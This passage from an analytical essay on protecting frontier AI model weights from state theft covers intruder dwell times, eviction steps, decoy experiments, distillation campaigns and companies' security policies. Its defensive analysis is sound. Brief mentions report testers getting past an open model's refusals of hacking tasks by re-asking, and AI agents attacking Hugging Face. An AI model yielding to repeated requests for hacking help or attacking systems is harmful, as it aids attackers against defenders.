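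Several organisations did find BRICKSTORM, however, by scanning their backups. An appliance that contacts an unknown internet address is also suspicious, because these devices normally only need to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer. A company with a complete list of its appliances could within days write a rule to flag such connections.

American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. If every intruder's expected stay were 393 days, the mean for BRICKSTORM, only about 1% would last five years. Volt Typhoon used stolen accounts and tools already built into the victims' systems, so there was little malicious software to find.

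Both groups' activities were easier to hide than the theft of model weights would be. The agencies believed that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services such as water and power in a future crisis, which requires access but not large transfers. Emails and source code are also far smaller than a model. The five years and the 393 days show how long a capable service can keep a foothold, but a thief who has to send out terabytes would probably not last as long.

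### Hardening a network that a state is already in

A state may have got into an AI company's network before the company began to harden it. If the intruder has the same daily risk of discovery as BRICKSTORM's operators, it has a 40% chance of still being there undetected after a 12-month programme of quick measures. For the average spy in Mandiant's cases, the chance is 13%. Better monitoring would lower both figures, but many of the other measures, such as security keys, don't stop an intruder who already has a backdoor.

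An intruder can also watch defenders tighten security. BRICKSTORM's operators often targeted the email of developers and system administrators, the people who would plan such work. In one case, they installed a new backdoor after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. The investigators could have cleaned every machine they knew was compromised and declared the network safe, only for the intruders to return through that backdoor.

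These cases suggest what it takes to evict a capable intruder:

1. Stop any large transfer immediately. Investigators often prefer to watch an intruder quietly until they know how far it has got, but a company that does this while its weights are leaving could lose them for good.
2. List every device on the network, including appliances and machines that someone should have switched off years ago. BRICKSTORM's operators typically kept two or more infected appliances in reserve.
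3. Plan the eviction on separate computers and phones, since the intruder may be reading the company's email.
4. Replace all passwords, keys and login tokens together. In one case the intruders appear to have extracted every password from the victim's password store, and any that the company left unchanged would have let them back in.
5. Rebuild infected machines from clean copies, because according to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM routinely survives standard clean-up and restarts.
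6. Keep watching for a year or more, and keep the logs for at least as long.

Partial measures can leave intruders inside a network. In December 2020, FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy disabled the SolarWinds malware everywhere with a kill switch they had found in its code. According to Mandia, this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. Senator Marco Rubio pointed out at the Senate hearing that the intruders had used different infrastructure and methods for each victim, so there was no standard procedure for cleaning up.

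The key in the Storm-0558 case shows how long a stolen secret can stay useful. Microsoft issued it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual process caused a major outage. If Microsoft had kept to its schedule, the key would presumably have been worthless by 2023, no matter when the group stole it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft and still didn't know how it happened nine months after discovering the intrusion.

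A company would therefore do better to search for intruders before it moves its weights to a central store, and to build that store on new machines with new accounts. If it reuses its existing administrators' accounts and appliances, it might be putting the weights in one place where an intruder who is already inside can reach them. These steps make the year's work slower and more expensive, but a quick programme could still do most of it.

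Changes like these can also force an intruder to use methods that are easier to detect, though they don't make it leave. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing the same mailboxes, which is much easier to notice than forged tokens. Microsoft also believes that the group had to run the 2023 operation from simpler infrastructure because someone had earlier disrupted its covert network, and this infrastructure was easier to identify once the investigation had begun.

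### The operations that nobody found

All these figures and cases come from operations that somebody discovered. Warner wondered whether the country would still not know about SolarWinds if FireEye had not noticed the intrusion and had not chosen to announce it, and Rubio thought the operation might still have been going on. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* likewise notes that the statistics leave out undiscovered and unreported attacks.

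The effect on dwell time can be large. Suppose the true mean time to discovery for some group is 1,000 days, but investigators only know about intrusions discovered within three years. The mean for those intrusions would be about 450 days. A recorded mean of 393 days is therefore compatible with a true mean more than twice as long. If the true mean is 1,000 days, the chance of catching a copy that takes 200 days is 18%, compared with 40% if the mean is 393 days.

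There is also some bias in the other direction. Google wrote about BRICKSTORM because its operators were exceptionally hard to find, so 393 days is long for a discovered operation, even if undiscovered ones last longer. RAND's interviews also showed that governments know of many intrusions the public never hears about.

The discoveries at FireEye, the State Department and Kaspersky are biased in the same way. They show that an ordinary control can expose an elite operation, but not how often this happens, because nobody can count the operations that such controls missed.

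As of early October 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading model's weights. The public accusations concern distillation. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American security agencies said in September that six China-based AI firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

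That silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20% chance that a state had started stealing weights a year ago. If thefts take 393 days to discover on average, this one would have a 40% chance of still being undiscovered, and perhaps half of discovered thefts would stay secret. Hearing nothing should then lower the 20% only to about 15%. The public accusations suggest that some Chinese firms thought distillation was worth a lot of effort, as one would expect if they didn't have the weights, but a government that had stolen them might not share them with six companies.

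### Testing decoys on professional attackers

Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers see every attacker, including those who would have got away. The best ones test decoys, which are fake computers, files or accounts that no employee has any reason to touch. Almost any contact with a decoy is suspicious, whereas most of the alerts a security team receives come from harmless activity. A company can also install decoys quickly, since they are mostly software.

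*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest of these experiments, which they designed for the US Department of Defense. A later paper, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), reports the results. Professional red-teamers each had a day to explore a private copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. They were to imagine that they belonged to a state-style hacking group that already had a foothold, and to find out as much as possible without endangering later operations.

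The researchers divided 123 participants into four groups. Two groups faced 50 decoys as well as the 50 real machines. Within each pair, the researchers told one group that there might be deception on the network and told the other nothing:

| Group | Participants | Average number of successful exploits they reported |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 |
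| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 |

All 60 people who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. On average, the first alert came after 21 minutes for those who had no warning and after 12 minutes for those who did. The warning seems to have made people look for the deception. Of the commands that named a particular machine, 52% named a decoy, which is close to what random choice would produce. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

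The evidence that decoys prevent theft is weaker. The researchers found signs of stolen files for 13 of the 63 participants without decoys and six of the 60 with them. A difference this large would arise by chance 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, though the paper's discussion calls the result significant. *The Moonraker Study*, an earlier experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, did find that deception on individual machines prevented computer specialists attacking a virtual network from completing a specific data theft.

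Red-teamers are probably the closest stand-in for a state service that researchers can recruit, but those in the study worked alone, used publicly available tools, and faced no consequences if they set off an alarm. They had one day, though more than half said a normal job takes a week or longer. The researchers had also left a well-known flaw unpatched on several machines. People in a hurry scan the whole network and try whatever looks vulnerable, so the red-teamers were bound to run into decoys.

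A state intruder can take its time. Mandia said that the SolarWinds intruders went after specific people and information and didn't go on "fishing expeditions", and BRICKSTORM's operators logged in to the machines they wanted with real passwords. An intruder who already knows which server holds the weights might never touch a decoy. So 60 out of 60 is probably close to the best result that decoys like these can achieve against a state.

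Other decoys might work better against a careful intruder. In the BRICKSTORM case where the intruders seem to have taken everything in a password store, a false password in the store would have exposed them as soon as they tried it. The Tularosa decoys only answered scans, and the researchers expect more realistic ones to work better. Nobody has published a test of either idea on intruders who have months to work.

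The network in the study had no human defenders, so the experiment measured only whether an alert would go off. The two groups who faced decoys triggered an average of about 12,000 and 20,000 alerts per person in one day, most of them for a single packet of data. A security team would still have had to notice the alerts, work out that they came from an intruder and cut the connection.

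## What a delay is worth

Even if a developer can only delay a theft, the delay may make the stolen weights less useful, because AI models go out of date quickly. Stolen weights help a state only while they are better than the models it can build or download itself, and those models keep improving while the theft is under way.

Suppose a state's own models are L months behind the developer's newest one when the developer finishes it, and the state completes its copy D months later. The stolen model then puts the state ahead of where it would otherwise have been for at most:

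Gain = L − D

If D is larger than L, the state gains nothing from stealing the weights, because by then it has an equally good model of its own. The gain is usually smaller than the formula gives, since the state also needs chips to run the model and people to put it to use.

The best-known estimate of L comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. With that lag, a state that took 20 days to copy a model, as in the earlier 1-terabyte example, would have 102 days of advantage, while a state that took 200 days would have none.

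This describes a single theft, but an intruder who stays in the network can start copying the newest model as soon as the previous copy is complete. If each copy takes 20 days and there is always a newer model to steal, the state's best stolen model is between 20 and 40 days old. The state then stays about a month behind the developer, instead of four months, until someone notices the intruder. If each copy took 200 days, the stolen models would be 200 to 400 days old, and the state's own models would be better.

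### How far behind the followers are

Open models are only a proxy for the models a thief already has. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so they are a reasonable guide to China's position, but a state may also have better models that it has not published. That would make L shorter than four months, though most of the other evidence suggests that it is longer.

Epoch AI used a lenient test of whether an open model had caught up. For each day in its study, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

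The size of the gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models were eight points behind on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is almost seven months of progress.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers tune these models more heavily for those tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though it describes its data as rough.

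The lag also differs between abilities, and evaluators disagree about which abilities lag most. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about six months behind overall, level with a model from December 2025, but only about four months behind at hacking, level with one from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, instead shows a larger gap in hacking, where GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the leading models had six to seven months earlier. Yet GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A state that wanted the American models' weights only for that task would have had little reason to steal them.

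| Basis for L | L | Gain left after 20 days | Gain left after 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average | 4 months | 102 days | None |
| Epoch AI, stricter test | 6 months | 163 days | None |
| Eight points at 14 points a year | 6.9 months | 189 days | 9 days |
| Epoch AI, hacking, upper end | 7 months | 193 days | 13 days |
| Average doubled to allow for private benchmarks | 8 months | 223 days | 43 days |

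In every row, the thief keeps most of the gain after a 20-day delay, but at most a fifth of it after a 200-day delay. The choice between a loose and a tight outbound limit therefore matters more than the exact value of L, at least within this range.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these estimates compare models that the public can use, but an intruder inside the company can also take unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an unusually direct view of how far ahead those might be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three recent unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July. If released models take three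 months to match that model, a thief four months behind the best released models is seven months behind the one it could steal.

METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This affects L because Epoch AI's lag measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, while a thief's gain depends on how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' current level. These times are equal only if both groups improve at the same steady pace. If the leaders have been improving twice as fast as the followers, the followers will need eight months to match the leaders' last four months of progress.

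If that correction applied on top of the one for private benchmarks, L would be about 16 months, and even a 200-day delay would leave the thief with nine months of advantage. This combination is pessimistic, because the followers are probably speeding up too, but it shows that a limit tight enough today might not be tight enough in a year.

The public can't check METR's estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR itself is quite uncertain about how to interpret it.

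### When the first weeks are worth the most

The formula also gives every month with the stolen model equal value. A model that speeds up AI research could be worth more in its first weeks, because the progress it enables lasts after the model is out of date.

If the state that is 122 days behind completes its copy after 20 days, its own researchers still need 102 days to build something as good. If the stolen model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as their own models do (an invented figure), they finish in 68 days, 34 days sooner than without the theft, and the state keeps that gain. If the copy takes 200 days, the stolen model is no better than the state's own models by then and does not speed up their work.

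Developers' own figures suggest that this effect is growing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from below 1% in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

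Anthropic reported these figures about itself. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how automated each one was. The share of tasks the AI leads also doesn't translate directly into faster work, since those may be the easier tasks.

METR's findings are better evidence on speed, although they too rest on Anthropic's data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People's impressions of their own speed are unreliable, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its employees do.

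A state that stole a model would probably get less out of it than the developer does. METR heard that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them, so the state would need good researchers and plenty of computing power of its own. Its existing models, only a few months behind, would already give it part of the benefit.

### Copying a model by questioning it

A state that can't get the weights can fall back on distillation. The fullest official account of it is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and think the Chinese government probably knew.

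The companies allegedly reach the models through "transfer stations", middlemen who get around the American developers' ban on customers in certain countries. They share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They collect the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies say this makes development significantly faster and cheaper and is the core of the companies' strategy.

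Part of the agencies' account conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September. DeepSeek can't have used either to train the original R1, so the agencies may have meant later versions.

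Sources also disagree about how much distillation explains. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for that model's results is that Z.ai "is very good at what they do", having worked on the same line of models since 2021. Skill and distillation could both have contributed, but only the distillation would stop if American developers found a way to block it.

However much distillation contributes, L already includes its effect, because the four-month lag is for an industry in which leading companies allegedly distil on a large scale. If developers blocked distillation, L would probably rise, and so would the value of stealing the weights. A developer that succeeds in blocking it should therefore expect more attempts on its weights. The agencies want developers to block it, for instance by subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese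 AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* adds that providers can quietly send such customers to a weaker model.

Distillation doesn't yield the complete model, though. The copier still has to train its own model, which learns only what the original reveals in its answers to the copier's questions. Distillation also can't replace the theft of an unreleased model, and L is largest for unreleased models.

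### Know-how that fits into a conversation

A state can also steal the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' July 2026 report for RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a four-month lead in know-how is equivalent to having about 40% more computing power, which would matter a great deal to a state short of chips.

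Limits on outbound data can't protect an idea that fits into a few sentences. Some of the 20 experts RAND consulted said that even the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts rated routes that involve people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. A company could therefore protect its weights well and still lose much of what it knows about making the next ones.

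Developers evidently think this know-how is worth protecting. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", in the words of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models much more useful. Using an insight takes chips, data and skilled engineers, however, and some insights stay valuable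 for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them.

The formula leaves out that a thief may learn some of these methods from the weights themselves, even if the copy arrives too late to be worth running.

Both substitutes reduce what a state gains by stealing the weights, so protecting the weights can deny it less. But a given delay then removes a larger share of that gain. If stolen know-how cut L from four months to two, a 20-day delay in completing the copy would remove a third of the gain instead of a sixth.

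### One secret copy, or a copy for everyone

Quick measures help much more against less capable attackers. In the invented example, they cut a mid-tier attacker's chance of success from 61% to 14%. The value of that reduction depends on what such a thief would do with the weights.

A state that steals a model in secret has good reason not to share it, since sharing would reveal the theft and end the state's advantage. It could use the model to find software flaws, spy on other governments, plan military operations and speed up its own research. Few criminals could do as much damage with it, and the victims might never learn why their rival had become so capable. But only one government would have the stolen model, and other governments can threaten or negotiate with that government.

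Criminals might sell the weights, and a disgruntled employee might put them online. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the release of open models with dangerous abilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Users can remove these models' safeguards. A leaked model would be just as hard to control, and its developer wouldn't have had the chance to test whether it was safe to release. The likely harms are fraud, ransomware and attacks on hospitals or other poorly defended organisations, carried out by many people at once.

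Open models already give some idea of this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Axios reports that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

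By the same formula, the extra harm from a leak is limited. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind the leaders at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A leak therefore mostly brings forward abilities that everyone would soon have anyway. Those months still matter, because they give defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws first. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. If open models don't match those jumps, a leak would do more damage.

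Defenders could use a leaked model too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. The article also includes the counterargument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Stolen weights would probably favor attackers even more, since a hospital's lawyers are unlikely to let it run a stolen model.

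If an employee published the weights, a top-tier state could download them without having to steal them. Preventing the leak denies the state that easy copy. It also preserves the benefit of slowing the state's own theft, because an outbound limit that stretches the copying to 200 days achieves very little if somebody posts the same weights online on day 30.

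## Whether partial hardening creates false confidence

Quick measures could do harm if they led people to act as though a top-tier state could no longer get the weights. People who raise this concern may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the others. A company might train or release a more dangerous model because it believes the weights are safe from theft. It might take money and attention away from long-lead measures to spend on quick ones. Or it might complete a checklist and mistake that for being secure.

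### Which attackers a developer says it can't stop

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), it disclosed that the security measures did not cover all state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the measures cover hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, and state groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that single out the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days. An overconfident company would probably have claimed protection against states, or at least kept quiet about the gap.

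The standard also excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. It covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic classes anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, as "sophisticated". Some of the measures still work against sophisticated insiders, since anyone who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval.

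Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced ASL-3 on 22 May. Until then, according to Anthropic's change log, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company may have been clarifying what its defences could do, or it may have lowered the standard to one it could meet in time.

The name ASL-3 could also mislead people because it sounds like RAND's SL3. An SL3 system should thwart insiders who have real access. A minister who confuses the two levels could credit the company with this protection, which it has disclaimed.

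Anthropic left out states because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The company had designed ASL-3 for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a powerful state already has weapons scientists. Its published case for releasing Opus 4 therefore depended on a top-tier state having little use for the weights, rather than on keeping the weights from it.

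That argument doesn't apply to every danger. A state with excellent weapons scientists could still gain a lot from a model that speeds up AI research. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic expected that models able to do such research on their own would need security against state-level theft.

### What the developer planned for more capable models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The company replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the whole industry ought to do from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors:

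| What the model could do | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Help expert-backed teams make new and far deadlier ones | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
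| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development |

Anthropic's actual security may exceed the minimum in the right-hand column. But the company writes that it can't commit to the middle column on its own, so it is prepared to build models whose weights it may be unable to protect as well as it thinks the industry should. Even SL4 is designed to withstand routine state operations, not top-priority ones.

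The company gives competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". People can reasonably object to this argument, but a company that publishes the gap between what it plans to do and what it recommends isn't acting out of false confidence.

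Other developers have added protections as their models became more capable. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report that Google strengthened its security after judging that a version of Gemini was nearing the ability to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

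A safeguard can make a company willing to release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Hardening can therefore lead to riskier models even if nobody is mistaken about how much protection it provides. The danger from a top-tier state still grows, because there is a more valuable model to steal.

Anthropic's published reasons for releasing Opus 4 and for changing its policy don't include a mistaken belief that its weights were safe from states. This is limited evidence, because public documents are unlikely to reveal such a mistake when the company itself doesn't know it is wrong. Other developers may also be more confident than Anthropic.

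Security specialists have not sounded confident. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, placed most companies between SL2 and SL3 in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 (*Security*). Both were informal guesses, but they suggest that security improved only modestly in 15 months.

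Ladish also described how a misleading sense of safety can arise. Hardly anyone in the audience had noticed malware on their computer in the past year, but Ladish thought half of them would have in 2000. Software makers had made everyone harder to hack, even for states, yet the best state services could still get into almost any target. A hardened AI company could be misled in the same way. Its security team would see fewer criminals and conclude that the defences were working, while intruders it had never been able to detect carried on.

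### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to protection by taking more risk. The usual example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt. For model weights, the expected harm from theft is:

Expected harm = P(theft) × H

Quick measures may lower the probability of theft but encourage a company to build a model that would do more harm if stolen. The benefit disappears once that harm has risen by the same factor as the probability of theft has fallen.

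In the earlier invented example, a year of quick measures cut a top-tier attacker's chance of success from 96% to 85%. The company would cancel that benefit by building a model only about an eighth more harmful if stolen. For the mid-tier attacker, whose chance fell from 61% to 14%, the model would have to be more than four times as harmful to cancel the benefit. If one attacker of each kind tried, and both would do the same amount of harm, the model would have to be nearly 60% more harmful.

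The false-confidence objection is therefore much stronger for someone who worries only about top-tier states, because a small change in the company's behaviour could outweigh all the protection that quick measures give against them. But only the extra risk caused by the hardening counts against it. A company that would have built the same model anyway, because its competitors were building one, keeps the full benefit of the hardening.

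The comparison with drivers is also loose. A driver who feels safer speeds up on the same journey, whereas a company decides over months and may have a written list of attackers it can't stop. Both should restrain the company, but the executives who set the pace may not know the defences' limits. Measuring the effect would require knowing what those executives would have done without the hardening, which outsiders can rarely find out.

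### Whether quick measures crowd out slow ones

Critics' best argument about timing comes from the draft SL5 standard. A company can't add long-lead measures at short notice, so if it spends a year on quick measures alone, it may lose that year for the long-lead ones. RAND answers that each higher security level includes the measures of the levels below. A company aiming for SL5 has to do the SL3 work anyway, and it can start the long-lead work at the same time.

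RAND is probably right about money. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. One figure measures staff and the other measures budget, but the gap between them is so large that cancelling the quick measures would pay for only a small part of SL5.

Attention is harder to divide. The engineers who can design an isolated network are often the same people who would be setting up access controls this year, and a company can't hire many more of them quickly. The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much delay would matter. Its figures for a top-tier attacker were a 96% chance of success with no measures, 85% with only the quick ones, 87% with only the long-lead ones and 56% with both. The table assumes that quick measures take one year and long-lead measures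 three, and that the attack is equally likely to come in any of the next six years:

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 96% | 85% | 85% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 72% |
| Quick measures first, long-lead measures a year late | 96% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 56% | 56% | 77% |
| Long-lead measures first, then quick ones | 96% | 96% | 96% | 87% | 56% | 56% | 81% |
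| Quick measures only | 96% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 87% |

Working on the quick and long-lead measures at the same time is best. Starting with the quick ones is still better than leaving them until last, even if that delays the long-lead ones by a year. The order in the third row would be better only if the delay exceeded about 1.8 years, or about 1.2 years if the harm from a theft doubled every year as models became more powerful.

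The last row is the outcome critics fear, in which a company finishes the quick measures and stops. A company might stop there even without false confidence. Ladish argued that commercial incentives may lead companies to reach SL3, and some of them SL4, but are very unlikely to lead them to SL5, because a company that paid for it would fall behind its competitors. Thiergart added that SL5, unlike the levels below it, requires companies and government to work together. Both obstacles would remain if the quick measures were dropped.

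Some quick measures also prepare for slower ones. Anthropic wrote that it may eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection, and that its limits on outbound data were a step in that direction. According to its change log, by April 2026, less than a year after it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic had also launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

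This is one company's account, and a company doesn't secure a place in a chip maker's design schedule by doing research. A signed contract for a building or hardware would be better evidence that quick measures weren't crowding out slow ones. A company can also choose quick measures that it later has to replace. If it spends its first year hardening rented cloud servers and then needs its own isolated site, it will have to redo some of the work.

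### When companies report on their own security

The evidence that companies can substitute checklists for security comes from other industries. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American compliance regimes, which require or reward particular security measures, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. One security expert told them that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the steps makes them secure.

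Audits have repeatedly found problems that companies' own reports missed:

| Field | How companies showed that they complied | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracting | Their own statements | Contractors applied the required controls inconsistently |
| Health care | Mostly their own assessments | Widespread non-compliance, with many organisations lacking basic safeguards |
| Payment cards | Scans by outside tools | Some scanners missed known flaws, and some companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
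| Electricity | Compliance with standards written by the industry | The standards left out some recognised good practice |
| Chemical plants | Security plans reviewed by the government | Officials hadn't updated the cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years |

The defence case is the most similar to AI security because foreign states are among the expected attackers. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, which are based on the controls in NIST SP 800-171. In 2019 auditors checked a sample of contractors and found missing multifactor authentication, poor handling of software flaws and badly protected sensitive information. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract.

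These audits show that self-reporting is unreliable, but not that a checklist made any contractor less secure than it would have been without one. A contractor that falsely claims to use multifactor authentication hasn't installed it, so its case is little evidence of whether that quick measure works. The electricity and chemical cases better support the claim that partial hardening creates false confidence, because a company in those industries could follow every rule and still be exposed. But none of the reviews tested whether a compliant company could keep out a top-tier state, and Mitch and colleagues had too little data on security outcomes to say which regimes work best.

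The number of companies also matters. American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and the office that enforces them was at one point down to 60 investigators, or more than 16,000 organisations each. Bengio and colleagues count only 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for advanced AI in 2025, few enough for a government to inspect each one thoroughly.

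AI companies are still exposed through their partners, as defence contractors are. Ladish described how China stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose designs and other intellectual property had cost over $50 billion. The intruders broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, but the 2019 auditors found defence contractors failing to meet similar requirements in their contracts.

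The rules for AI companies are also looser than those for defence contractors, since most are voluntary and the companies write them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had kept them.

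The scores cover all catastrophic risks, not just theft, and they measure companies' written promises. A company's security could be much better or worse than its document suggests. But a government that relied on these documents would have little evidence for judging whether weights were safe.

Anthropic's standard anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would work on security, and its report describes the 5.2% as fulfilling that commitment. That figure can look more informative than it is, because it shows how many people Anthropic assigned to security, not what they achieved. The same report is more revealing where Anthropic says it is still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An exception might be a single old account, and one such account was enough for the Russian group that broke into Microsoft.

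Legal penalties can make this worse. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Such fines encourage developers to keep their promises, but also to promise less. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its policy. Instead, it stopped using fixed levels for its most demanding recommendations. This avoids an easy test, but it also leaves outsiders without a definite test for judging whether the company has fallen short.

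### Remedies that either side could accept

Critics and supporters of quick measures could agree on most of the proposed remedies for false confidence, because these change what people believe about the defences without removing the defences.

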